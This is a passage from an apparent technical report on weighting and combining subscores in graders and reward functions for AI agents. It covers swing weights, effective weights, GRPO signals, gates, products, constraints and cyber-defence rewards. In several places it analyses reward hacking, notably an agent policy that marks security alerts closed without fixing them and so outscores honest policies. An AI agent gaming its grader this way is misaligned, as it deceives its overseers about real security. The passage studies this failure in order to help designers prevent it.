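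4. Ask what each other swing is worth by comparison. The sales swing is worth $50,000, so it gets 56 points. The spending swing is worth $5,000 and gets 6.
5. Divide by the total, which gives weights of about 0.62, 0.34 and 0.03.

These weights apply to subscores that run from 0 at the chosen worst level to 1 at the chosen best. The shop's existing subscores have wider ranges. The security swing covers 0.6 of the old scale and the other two cover 0.5 each, so the designers must divide each weight by that fraction and rescale, which returns the weights to 0.58, 0.38 and 0.04. The procedure is for owners who can't write a value function but can say which of two improvements they would rather have. Owners who can put a dollar value on everything don't need it.

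Groups can also use it. In the version that Parnell and Trainor describe, each member spreads 100 points over the swings, members with outlying votes explain their reasoning, and the group votes again until it agrees on how to rank the swings. Everyone then votes once more, keeping to that ranking, and the group averages the results. If disagreement remains, the analysts record it and check whether it changes the preferred option, though it often doesn't.

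Parnell and Trainor add a matrix that places each measure by its importance and by how much it varies, with the highest weights going to measures that are high on both. One purpose of the matrix is to record the reason for each weight. The US Army used the matrix to score about 100 installations for a 2005 round of base closures, and three experienced analysts needed several hours to define its rows and columns.

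There is better evidence that people fail to adjust weights for the range of outcomes than that swing weights fix the problem. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* tested this adjustment, which the theory requires, in two experiments and found that directly stated importance weights did not change with the range. Parnell and Trainor have seen the same problem in teaching, where students say they understand swing weights but go back to importance when they assign the numbers.

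*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* found that swing weights were fairly consistent and agreed fairly well with weights from other methods. But they matched the weights of Department of Energy managers poorly enough to cast doubt on their usefulness. Pricing out, where people put a money value on each improvement, matched the managers' weights best, but its weights differed from those of the other methods. A sensible designer would treat any such set of weights as a first draft and translate it back into exchange rates, because an owner who has assigned 0.2 to efficiency may well change her mind when she learns that a saved dollar counts as much as five dollars of sales.

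### How much each dimension moves the score

You can't tell from the weights alone, even well-chosen ones, how much each dimension contributes to the differences between total scores. Suppose the designers collect several hundred finished runs from honest agents. Nearly all the agents handle alerts about equally well, so the security subscore has a standard deviation of only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for efficiency and 0.25 for revenue. If the three subscores are uncorrelated, the variance of the total score is the sum of three terms, each the square of the product of a subscore's weight and its standard deviation.

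| Dimension | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 1.4% |
| Revenue | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 94.8% |
| Efficiency | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 3.8% |

The last column shows the effective weights. The formula gives security a weight of 40 percent, but ranking these agents by score means ranking them almost entirely by sales.

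*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) studies this gap in composite indicators, the weighted averages used to rank countries and universities. In its introductory example, a dean scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1, all uncorrelated, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the total. The paper prints 1/63 for each of the others, but that must be a slip, since its formula gives 1/9 and the shares add up to 1 only with that value. Scaling every variable to run from 0 to 1, as most indicators do and as the shop does, doesn't prevent the problem, because variables with the same range can still have very different variances.

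Correlation between variables can also make their influence on the total unequal. In a second version of the example, the dean gives all three variables the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A lecturer could reasonably complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though the formula weights them equally.

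In real rankings, too, a variable's weight can differ from its influence on the score. In the 2008 university table of the Times Higher Education Supplement, the student–teacher ratio had a weight of 0.20 and recruiters' opinion a weight of 0.10. Paruolo and colleagues estimated that holding the ratio fixed would reduce the variance of the final score by about 20 percent on average, while holding recruiters' opinion fixed would reduce it by about 54 percent.

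When subscores are correlated, percentage shares can stop making sense. The classical definition of a subscore's effective weight is the covariance between the weighted subscore and the total, divided by the variance of the total. Suppose runs are split evenly between policies A and B, and relative to B, A gains 0.24 on security but loses 0.12 on revenue and 0.10 on efficiency, for a net lead of 0.02. The effective weights are then 1,200 percent for security, −600 percent for revenue and −500 percent for efficiency. These add up to 100 percent, but they can't be read as shares because two are negative and one exceeds 100 percent. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their measure because it is never negative, although its values can add up to more than 100 percent when variables are correlated.

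Adjusting the weights until the effective weights match the advertised ones is not always possible, and in the shop it would be unwise. Paruolo and colleagues work out when it can be done, and for most of the indicators they examined, no set of non-negative weights would do it. In the shop, giving the three dimensions equal shares of the variance would take weights of about 0.70, 0.08 and 0.21. Ten points of alerts would then make up for some $83,000 of sales, although the owners value them at $15,000. If every agent handles alerts about equally well, it is right for security to have little effect on which agent ranks first.

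A faithful grader needs the right exchange rates, but its effective weights can be lopsided. A very low effective weight is still a reason to look more closely. For security, it could mean that the agents are equally secure, or that the scanner gives nearly all of them the same score whatever they do. Effective weights also describe only one collection of runs. Adding agents that ignore all alerts would raise security's share sharply, even though the formula hasn't changed.

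### What the weights do in training

Spread matters even more when the score trains an agent. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times. It subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. Any part of the score that is the same for every attempt therefore cancels out.

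Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, derive this for a grader made of pass-or-fail criteria. They train an agent on tasks that span several simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases. Let *b*ᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt *i* passes criterion *j* and 0 if it fails, let *p*ⱼ be the share of attempts that pass, and let *w*ⱼ be the weight. The training signal for attempt *i* is then proportional to

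Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*b*ᵢⱼ − *p*ⱼ)

The term is 0 when every attempt fails criterion *j* (*b*ᵢⱼ and *p*ⱼ are both 0) or every attempt passes it (both are 1), regardless of the size of *w*ⱼ.

The same subtraction works on the shop's subscores. With the standard deviations above, security typically moves an attempt's score 0.012 from the mean and revenue moves it 0.100, so the push towards better sales is about eight times as strong. If no attempt in the group fixes an alert, there is no push towards better security, and raising the security weight from 0.4 to 0.8 would not create one. The agent first needs some attempts that do better on security than others, which the designers can arrange with easier shops or demonstrations to imitate.

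*CompoWorld* also gives more weight to the criteria the agent fails most often, setting each criterion's weight to 0.01 plus the share of attempts that failed it. In a group of eight attempts, a criterion that seven pass gets a weight of 0.135, and one that a single attempt passes gets 0.885. The run with these changing weights started behind the run with equal weights, overtook it around step 50, and at step 140 scored about 0.76 on the evaluation set, compared with 0.67. That is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two smoothed training curves. Reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks, and most of the system's improvement came from the earlier imitation stage.

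Shifting weights suit those tasks because a task succeeds only if all its criteria pass, so only a complete success scores 1, whatever the weights. The shop has no equivalent of complete success, because its owners want to trade some security against some revenue. If its weights shifted with the pass rates, the rate of exchange between security and revenue would shift too, and the agent would pursue a slightly different goal in every group.

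In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested what happens when designers give more weight to the dimension they care about. They used language models that turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Their grader has three dimensions: syntax (whether the diagram obeys the rules of the notation), readability, and fidelity to a reference diagram. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with either equal weights or 0.6 on one dimension and 0.2 on each of the others. Other variations brought the total to 48 configurations, and they evaluated each on 105 new descriptions.

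For models that had first learned from example diagrams, these were the scores on the dimension that received the extra weight:

| Dimension with weight 0.6 | Llama, equal → extra weight | Qwen, equal → extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.888 → 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.923 → 0.946 |
| Fidelity | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.548 |

Giving a dimension extra weight raised the score for that dimension in one of six cases, and in that case Qwen's syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.812. The worst case was Llama with extra weight on syntax, which ended up producing similar, rule-breaking diagrams regardless of the description.

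The fault lay in the learning, not in the syntax-heavy grader's weights. Under the syntax-heavy formula, the average scores of the Llama model trained with equal weights give 0.86, while those of the Llama model trained on that formula give 0.68. Training therefore failed to find behaviour that its own grader would have scored far higher. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the method, which compares four attempts at a time, had too little signal to learn from when the attempts barely differed in syntax. This fits the derivation in *CompoWorld*, but they did not test it directly.

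They recommend equal weights as the default, but their data support this less firmly than they suggest. Llama scored 0.869 and 0.926 on syntax under two equal-weight rewards that were mathematically identical but ran through separate code, so differences of 0.06 can arise with no change in the weights. When Llama skipped the example diagrams, one of the equal-weight runs collapsed to 0.664 on syntax, below all three unequal weightings. The averages also leave out invalid diagrams, and the number of valid ones ranged from 26 to 104 out of 105. The drop from 0.926 to 0.662 is too large to dismiss as noise between similar runs, but lopsided weights may be only one of several causes of such a collapse in this model.

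In a second experiment, the choice of weights hardly mattered. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents to be both safe and helpful. Their grader covered tool choice, tool inputs, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. On three models, they compared fixed weights with weights that a language model wrote for each task. Safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and scores on a test of ordinary tool use differed by −1.0 to +0.8 points. Apart from the 3-point gain on one model, these differences would be hard to tell from chance.

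One likely reason is that the dimensions seldom conflict. An agent that properly refuses a harmful request calls no dangerous tool, passes no dangerous input and gives a safe response. That attempt is the best on every safety dimension, so it scores highest under any sensible weights. Removing a dimension had larger effects. Without the term for response safety, the safety score fell by 12.0 points, to 72.1. Without the term for safe inputs, the tool-use score fell by 3.8 points but the safety score rose by 6.2, to 90.3, which a designer would not have guessed from the term's name.

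The mix of tasks also affects how much each dimension counts. Loye and colleagues give helpfulness a weight of 3.0 on harmless tasks, 2.5 on sensitive ones and 0 on harmful ones, but 2,000 of their 2,353 training tasks are harmful and only 118 are harmless. If every dimension applies wherever its weight allows, helpfulness carries about 6 percent of the total weight over the whole training set. Designers who set weights for each kind of task should also calculate each dimension's share over the whole training set, since it can differ greatly from what the weights for any one kind of task suggest.

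### Weights as incentives

So far the right weights have been those that match the goal's exchange rates. This assumes that the subscores measure what they should. When some don't, the best weights for training an agent can differ from the best weights for describing the goal.

The garage that does better with a weaker incentive for completed repairs is one case of a general result, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer pays a rate for each unit of measured output. In the simplest interesting case the employer can measure the first task, with some error, and cannot measure the second at all. The best pay rate for the first task is then

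(*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *R*)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what an extra unit of each task is worth to the employer, and *k* is how much of the second task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the first. *R* grows with the error in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. If the second task didn't exist and the measurement were perfect, the employer would pay the full value, *B*₁. The other terms are reasons to pay less, except that when the tasks help each other, *k* is negative and is a reason to pay more.

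In the shop, revenue is fairly easy to measure, and the honest treatment of customers isn't in the score. Suppose each extra dollar of sales that the agent makes under pressure costs the owners 40 cents in lost goodwill. Then the incentive for revenue should be 60 cents per dollar of sales, even though the owners value a dollar of sales at a dollar. If the lost goodwill were more than a dollar, the owners should give revenue no weight and find another way to encourage sales.

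An AI agent earns no wage and has no dislike of uncertain pay, so *R* does not apply to it unchanged. The numerator applies better, because an agent has a limited number of steps in each run, and effort on one dimension often leaves less for another.

Measurement error still matters in training, but for a different reason. Luck in the number of customers widens the spread of the revenue subscore, and the training signal depends on spread. The more sales depend on luck, the more revenue influences which attempts the method reinforces, and the more of that influence is random. The employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model would respond to a noisy measure by lowering the pay rate tied to it. A method that compares raw scores within a group doesn't correct for noise, so the designers have to do so by lowering the weight or averaging over more runs.

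The two kinds of weight differ most on security. The weight that matches the goal is 0.58, but it applies to alerts the agent has fixed, and the grader counts only whether alerts are closed. Under the original weights, policy B can raise its score by 0.28 by marking its remaining alerts closed without fixing them. Under the goal's weights, doing so would raise it by 0.40. By adopting the goal's weights, the designers would correct an error in the exchange rates but also increase the reward for false entries. Lowering the weight on security reduces that reward, but it also reduces the reward for real repairs.

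## Choosing how the subscores are combined

A weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain in one dimension can make up for any loss in another, and that the rate of exchange is constant. In the constructed shop's grader, $10,000 of sales always offsets a drop of ten percentage points in the share of alerts fixed, whether the shop had been fixing nearly all its alerts or hardly any.

A sum is also the right rule for the owners' value function. The function is linear because each extra repair lowers the probability of a breach by the same amount, a breach costs $500,000 however well the shop is doing, and the owners care only about expected dollars.

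Suppose instead that a breach has no direct cost but closes the shop permanently, and that the monthly profit *p* and monthly breach probability *q* stay constant until then. On average, the shop lasts 1/*q* months and earns *p*/*q* in total. Policy A earns $3.2 million over 50 months, while B earns $495,000 over five. Fixing one more alert in every hundred would now raise A's total as much as an extra $11,300 of monthly profit would, but B's only as much as an extra $1,500 or so. No constant weight on security is right for both policies, because the total is monthly profit multiplied by expected lifetime, not a weighted sum of the two.

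The other assumption, that a high subscore can make up for a low one, fails when there is a legal minimum. If a regulator shuts any shop that leaves more than a fifth of its alerts open, no amount of sales can make up for exceeding that limit.

### A compromise that no weights select

A weighted sum can also rank a compromise that the designers want below the alternatives. For example, three policies might have subscores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Many designers would choose the third, since each of the others fails completely on one dimension. If the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, with *w* between 0 and 1, the policies score *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. At least one of *w* and 1 − *w* is always 0.5 or more, so the third policy never scores highest. Multiplying the subscores gives 0, 0 and 0.2025, and taking the lower of the two gives 0, 0 and 0.45, so the third policy scores highest under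 either rule.

The third policy is Pareto optimal because no other policy does at least as well on both dimensions and better on one. Such policies form the Pareto front. On a graph with one dimension on each axis, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outward until it touches the last available point. If the front has a dent, the line stops at the points on either side and never reaches the ones inside.

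*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines the problem for optimisation in general, and *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) raises it for reinforcement learning. In their MIT lecture slides, de Weck and Willcox add that varying the weights in finer steps doesn't help, and that evenly spaced weights often yield solutions bunched in a few places. The three policies show both effects, since the winner jumps directly from (0, 1) to (1, 0) as *w* passes 0.5.

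An important exception arises when policies may randomise. An agent that tosses a coin between the first two policies averages 0.5 on each dimension, which beats 0.45 on both. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) showed that such randomisation makes the set of achievable scores convex. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. This can fail if policies must be deterministic.

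Whether the exception helps depends on how much the owners care about averages. Somebody with a thousand small shops might accept a mixture, but the owner of one shop would get either no security or no revenue. If the grader multiplies the subscores, the coin toss scores 0 when they are multiplied within each run, because every run contains a zero, and 0.25 when they are averaged across runs first. With any rule other than a weighted sum, designers therefore have to decide whether to combine the subscores within each run or after averaging across runs.

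With a sum, the order makes no difference, which also makes sums convenient for training. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that a linear rule turns a problem with several rewards into an ordinary problem with one, because the weighted rewards still add up over time. This isn't guaranteed for other increasing rules. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) says linear rules are by far the most popular, and convenience probably explains much of their popularity.

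### Gates

For the shop, a gate with a threshold of 0.8 on security gives this rule:

score = 0 if *s* < 0.8, and 0.4*s* + 0.4*r* + 0.2*e* otherwise

This suits a legal minimum. Policy B drops to zero, but policy C still passes on the strength of its false entries.

The gate also increases the gain from false entries. Suppose an agent that follows B falsely marks enough alerts closed to report 0.8. Its score rises from 0.70 to 0.90 under the plain sum and from 0 to 0.90 under the gated sum, a gain more than four times as large.

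An honest agent faces a different problem, because repairs beyond 0.8 add nothing to the score if the designers use the gate in place of the security term. The other weights then become two thirds for revenue and one third for efficiency, and the thrifty variant, which stops at exactly 0.8, beats A by 0.70 to 0.60 although it is worth $12,000 less. Keeping the security term alongside the gate is not enough. The ten extra points of repairs in policy A add 0.04 to the score, but their $3,000 cost subtracts 0.06. A comes out ahead only with weights close to the goal's own (0.58, 0.38 and 0.04), so designers still need accurate weights to rank the shops that pass the gate.

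Gates can also stall training. If an agent's attempts fix between 30 and 70 percent of alerts and the gate requires more, they all score zero, and the better attempts get no reinforcement. A designer can start with a lower threshold and raise it as the agent improves.

In OpenEnv, the effect of a gate depends on where the designer puts it. Inside a WeightedSum, it can cancel only its own term. One example in Hugging Face's tutorial gives compilation a gated weight of 0.2, so code that doesn't compile loses 0.2 and can still earn points for style. If the shop's designers gated security this way, policy B would still score 0.58.

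A designer who wants one failed part to cancel the whole score needs the Sequential component, which runs its parts in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them does. The tutorial puts a gate on compilation first, then a gate that requires half the tests to pass, then a weighted sum of tests and style. Passing just under half the tests earns 0, and passing exactly half earns 0.65 if the style is perfect. The tests also count in the sum, so the agent still gains by passing more than half. Stopping at the first zero also saves money when a later part is a slow test run or a call to a language model.

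### Products and minima

A product multiplies the subscores, so a zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero. The weights become exponents:

score = *s*^0.4 × *r*^0.4 × *e*^0.2

A policy at 0.3 on security gains more from an extra point than a policy at 0.9 does, which suits designers who want balance. Fairness researchers use a product called Nash social welfare for this reason, with users in place of dimensions, as *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* notes. In the shop example, the product gives A 0.69 and B 0.60, a wider margin than the sum's 0.02.

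When subscores are multiplied, the ranking can depend on where each scale has its zero. Without exponents, *s* × *r* × *e* gives A 0.25 and B 0.27, because A spends $6,000 of a notional $10,000 budget and so has an efficiency of only 0.4. If the designers measure spending against $20,000 instead, A's efficiency becomes 0.7 and B's 0.95, and A wins by 0.44 to 0.29, even though nothing about the shops has changed. In a weighted sum, if the designers also correct the weight for the new range, moving a subscore's zero adds the same amount to every policy's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

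Taking the minimum scores a run by its lowest subscore. This suits a system that is only as good as its weakest part. It also suits planning under uncertainty, where each subscore is the agent's result under a different theory of how the world works. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that taking the minimum in this case amounts to planning for the worst case.

The minimum ignores everything except the lowest subscore. Here is how the rules compare for the shop's five policies:

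| Policy | Value | Sum | Gated sum | Plain product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $54,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Thrifty variant | $42,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| Cautious shop | $4,000 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| B | −$1,000 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| C | −$46,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

A and the cautious shop tie on the minimum because both spend $6,000, even though A is worth $50,000 more. An agent trained on this score would start by cutting spending, which the owners care about least. C ranks first under every rule, and would under any other rule that rewards higher subscores.

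Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarisation, a more flexible version of taking the minimum. It multiplies each dimension's shortfall from the best achievable result by a weight, then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, it prefers (0.45, 0.45), which falls short by 0.55 on both dimensions, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each fall short by 1 on one dimension. With suitable weights, the rule can reach any Pareto-optimal policy, even without randomisation.

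Training on a minimum is harder than training on a sum. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the minimum with a search for the weights that make the best achievable weighted sum lowest, and solves an ordinary weighted-sum problem for each set it tries. In the three-policy case, the search would end at equal weights, where the best sum is 0.5. The coin toss achieves a minimum of 0.5 on its averages. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same weighted sum at equal weights, so the weights alone don't determine whether the agent should mix them.

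### Priority orders and constraints

A strict priority order ranks policies by the most important dimension and uses the next only to break ties. With security first, a policy that fixes 91 percent of alerts and sells nothing ranks above policy A, which fixes 90 percent and sells $70,000, even though the first policy would lose the owners $14,500. When measures vary continuously, exact ties are rare, so the lower priorities rarely affect the ranking. The rule works better with coarse levels, such as pass or fail.

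A weighted sum can have the same effect when subscores have only a few levels. If security is pass or fail and has a weight of 0.6, the other dimensions can never outweigh it. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a similar method to train agents that search for information. The reward is the quality of the final answer, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for finding the right material along the way. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a worthless one, but the bonus can reverse the order of two answers when their quality is closer. For example, an answer of quality 0.6 with the full bonus scores 0.85 and beats an answer of quality 0.8 with no bonus. The researchers chose the size of the bonus after checking how often different sizes would change the ranking on 3,840 saved attempts.

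Constrained optimisation treats one dimension as a requirement and maximises the rest. The shop's agent could maximise *U* = 0.4*r* + 0.2*e* as long as its average security is at least 0.8. A common method trains the agent on

*U* + λ(*s* − 0.8)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(0.8 − average *s*))

Here η is a small step size. When security is below the requirement, λ rises and repairs become more valuable, and when security is above it, λ falls. The agent trains on a weighted sum throughout, but the designers set the required level of security and the procedure adjusts the weight λ to meet it.

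When A, B and the thrifty variant are all available, the agent prefers B until λ reaches 0.32. Above that it prefers the thrifty variant, which meets the requirement exactly, so λ stops changing. If λ rises above 0.6, the agent switches to A, security exceeds 0.8, and λ falls again. By the end of training the agent settles on the thrifty variant, so repairs past 0.8 bring no lasting benefit, as with a bare gate.

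Without the thrifty variant, the agent does best by following A in five runs out of six and B in the sixth. Average security is then exactly 0.8, but one run in six has a 20 percent chance of a breach. A gate on each run would prevent this. In practice, λ may also keep rising and falling, causing the agent to switch back and forth between A and B. If no policy can meet the requirement, λ grows without limit, and security eventually outweighs everything else. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) names several published algorithms for constrained training, including RCPO and CRPO.

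### Can one number be enough?

Every rule except the constraint and the strict priority order reduces each run to a single number, and some researchers think one number is not enough. *Reward is enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton (2021), proposed that intelligence and its abilities serve to maximise a single numerical reward. *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), replied that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective.

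Silver et al. assume that one number can represent a wide range of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew et al. reply that weighted sums miss policies in concave regions of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. The first objection applies only to sums, and subscores can also be combined into a single number by multiplying them. The second is correct when the objectives are measured continuously, but not when each has a finite number of levels.

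Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make the objection more precise. They show that when policies are ranked by their average results on several dimensions, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking is based on a weighted sum of those averages. Apart from degenerate cases, it cannot reproduce rankings based on priority orders, minima or constraints. For example, an agent might be able to earn one point on either of two dimensions at each step and try to maximize the lower of its two totals. Its best choice depends on what it has already earned, which the reward cannot take into account. They prove a similar result about attitudes to risk, which counts against the position of Silver and his co-authors.

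The result matters less for a grader that scores finished runs. If the simulator's state includes running totals, the grader can reward the minimum or product of the subscores at the end. The agent then maximises the average of the minimum rather than the minimum of the averages, and the owner of a single shop would probably prefer the former. Skalse and Abate object that tailoring a reward like this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward may not work elsewhere. Designers who built the simulator have that knowledge, but the reward may still fail if they move the agent to a real shop. Skalse and Abate's theorem also concerns whole rankings of policies. If the designers only want to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, some reward will do that.

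Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what must be true of a goal for one number to suffice. They address an earlier claim of Sutton's, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. They show that this holds exactly when preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equal.
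- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: for any three prospects, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- A condition on timing, which lets the reward depend on the latest step instead of the whole history.

The constrained shop's preferences violate independence. Policy A meets the security requirement and B doesn't, so A is better. If each is mixed with A, in proportions of nine to one, the first mixture is just A, with *U* = 0.36. The second has an average security of 0.84, which meets the requirement, and *U* = 0.38, so it is now the better of the two and the order has reversed. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue that constrained problems fall outside the hypothesis. This could be a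 limit of single rewards or a reason to distrust constraints on averages, and the second reading seems more natural for a shop that faces one month at a time.

Completeness is the condition designers are most likely to break. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that can't be compared. Owners who know the cost of a breach only as a wide range cannot yet rank the cautious shop against B, but any single score will rank the two anyway.

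The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and his co-authors say that a solution for a single cumulative reward covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that one reward is the special case of several. They are right about algorithms, since a method that handles three rewards can handle one. But an agent still has to rank its options in order to choose. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, accept that the user finally gets a single quantity from a policy. They argue for separate rewards because fixing the formula that combines them before the agent learns is sometimes impossible or undesirable. A designer who expects the owners to change their minds could train several agents with different trade-offs and choose later.

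Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that the brain weighs them differently as circumstances change. They grant that evolution, which produced those drives, has a single objective. This helps Silver's side, because it suggests that one objective can give rise to many. Vamplew and colleagues answer that designers who already know the objectives would do better to build them in than to wait for an agent to discover them.

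Their last argument is about safety. Silver and his co-authors imagine an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects, and that might learn to use tools, persuade people or found a company to get more. Vamplew and colleagues think such single-mindedness is dangerous. They want agents to keep their objectives separate, so that people can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and change it. In the shop, this would expose policy B, because its subscores of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.9 show that it neglects security, which can't be seen from its total of 0.70, but it would not expose policy C, whose subscores are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9.

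## Checking the measures of security, revenue and efficiency

Better weights and a better combining rule don't fix the problem with policy C, so the designers of the constructed shop have to compare what they want with what the grader counts for each subscore. Then they can look for ways to raise the count that leave what they want unchanged or make it worse. Recent experiments have found such ways for all three dimensions, though one of the experiments mostly shows how training can fail even when the measure is sound.

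### Security in simulated networks

The owners want to keep attackers out, but the grader counts alerts with the status "closed". An agent can close an alert without repairing anything, a repair can fail, and the scanner can miss a hole that an attacker would find. Researchers who train agents to defend computer networks use a more direct measure. They run a simulated attacker against the system and record how far it gets.

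*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2 (CAGE-2), one of the most popular simulators for the purpose. It imitates a factory network with 13 machines. Five are ordinary user computers. A firewall separates these from three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and a second firewall separates those from three operational computers and the operational server, which the factory needs to run. The attacker starts on one user computer, from which the defender cannot remove it, and tries to get through the enterprise servers to the operational server and disrupt it. At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions, such as inspecting a machine, planting a decoy service, or restoring a machine to a clean state, which removes the attacker from it.

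The defender's reward at each step is

−0.1(*h* − 1) − *v* − *b* − 10*i*

Here *h* is the number of user and operational computers that the attacker fully controls, *v* is the number of servers it controls, *b* is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and *i* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The −1 accounts for the permanent foothold. The best possible total is zero.

The penalty for restoring a machine therefore equals the penalty for losing an enterprise server for one step, or a user computer for ten. The penalty for one disruption of the operational server equals that for ten restorations. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, explain that restoring is penalised because it disrupts ordinary users. The exact sizes of the penalties are harder to justify. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards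 in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out that the penalty for losing the operational server is no larger than for losing an enterprise server, although the loss puts the attacker one move from its target. Losing an operational computer carries the same penalty as losing a user computer, although the operational computer is also much closer to the target.

The choice of attacker also affects the score, and can change which defender appears more secure. Kiely and colleagues tested submitted defenders against two attackers, one that knows the network and goes straight to the operational server, and one that explores each part of the network in turn. Over 100 steps, one submission lost about 13.8 points to the direct attacker and 16.6 to the explorer, while another lost about 11.4 and 19.4.

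The timing of the reward creates a less obvious gap. The attacker and the defender both act within each step, but the simulator computes the reward only at the end. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it before the step ends, the reward does not reflect the loss. In reality, the attacker might have copied the machine's files in the meantime.

For this reason, Bates and colleagues compare agents by a ground-truth score that they keep out of training. The score for each step is the number of machines the attacker holds midway or at the end, whichever is larger, so lower is better. If the attacker holds three machines midway and two at the end, the score is 3. In one setting, agents earned a perfect reward of 100 points in 100 steps, although the attacker held a machine at some moment in about 90 of those steps. No defender could have done better there, because the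 attacker moved first, but the perfect reward would have misled an owner about how often the attacker held a machine.

### Five rewards, one yardstick

Bates and colleagues built that setting in a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, as a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed point and attacks in nine steps out of ten, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the extended version, place a decoy. They also varied whether the attacker moves first, the defender moves first, or the two alternate in going first, which means the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row.

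The team compared five rewards. Three are sparse, meaning they are zero except in a few situations, and two are dense, meaning they change with almost everything that happens. For each combination of reward, network size and order of play, they trained agents in 25 independent runs and tested each one over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives the average ground-truth score in Yawning Titan with decoys.

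| Reward | Points at each step | Machines held by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds nothing | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds everything | 10.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | both of the above | 2.00 |
| Dense | −1 for each machine held | 6.29 |
| Dense with action costs | as above, minus 0.5 per restoration and smaller charges | 6.21 |

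The sparse positive and sparse positive-negative rewards beat the other three by clearly more than the margins of error, and their lead generally grows with the size of the network. In the chain of 50 machines, when the attacker moved first, all 25 runs with each of these two rewards reached the best possible score of 0.9. No run with either dense reward reached it, and the averages for the two dense rewards were 12.5 and 10.1.

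Bates and colleagues conclude that dense rewards bias agents towards worse strategies. That may be true of the dense reward with action costs, which are somewhat arbitrary. But it doesn't explain the results for the plain dense reward, which subtracts one point for each machine the attacker holds and is therefore almost the same as the ground-truth score. When the attacker moved first, the agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored a machine at every step, so the attacker held no machines at the end of each step. The plain dense reward would have given that strategy 0, its maximum score. The agents trained on the plain dense reward lost an average of 493 points per episode.

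So the measure was faithful, but the training failed to find the behavior that the measure rewarded most. The same thing happened with the language models that Rombach and colleagues trained with extra weight on syntax. Before blaming the measure for a bad agent, a designer should score a good policy, written by hand if necessary, with the same grader. If the good policy scores higher than the agent, the problem is in the training.

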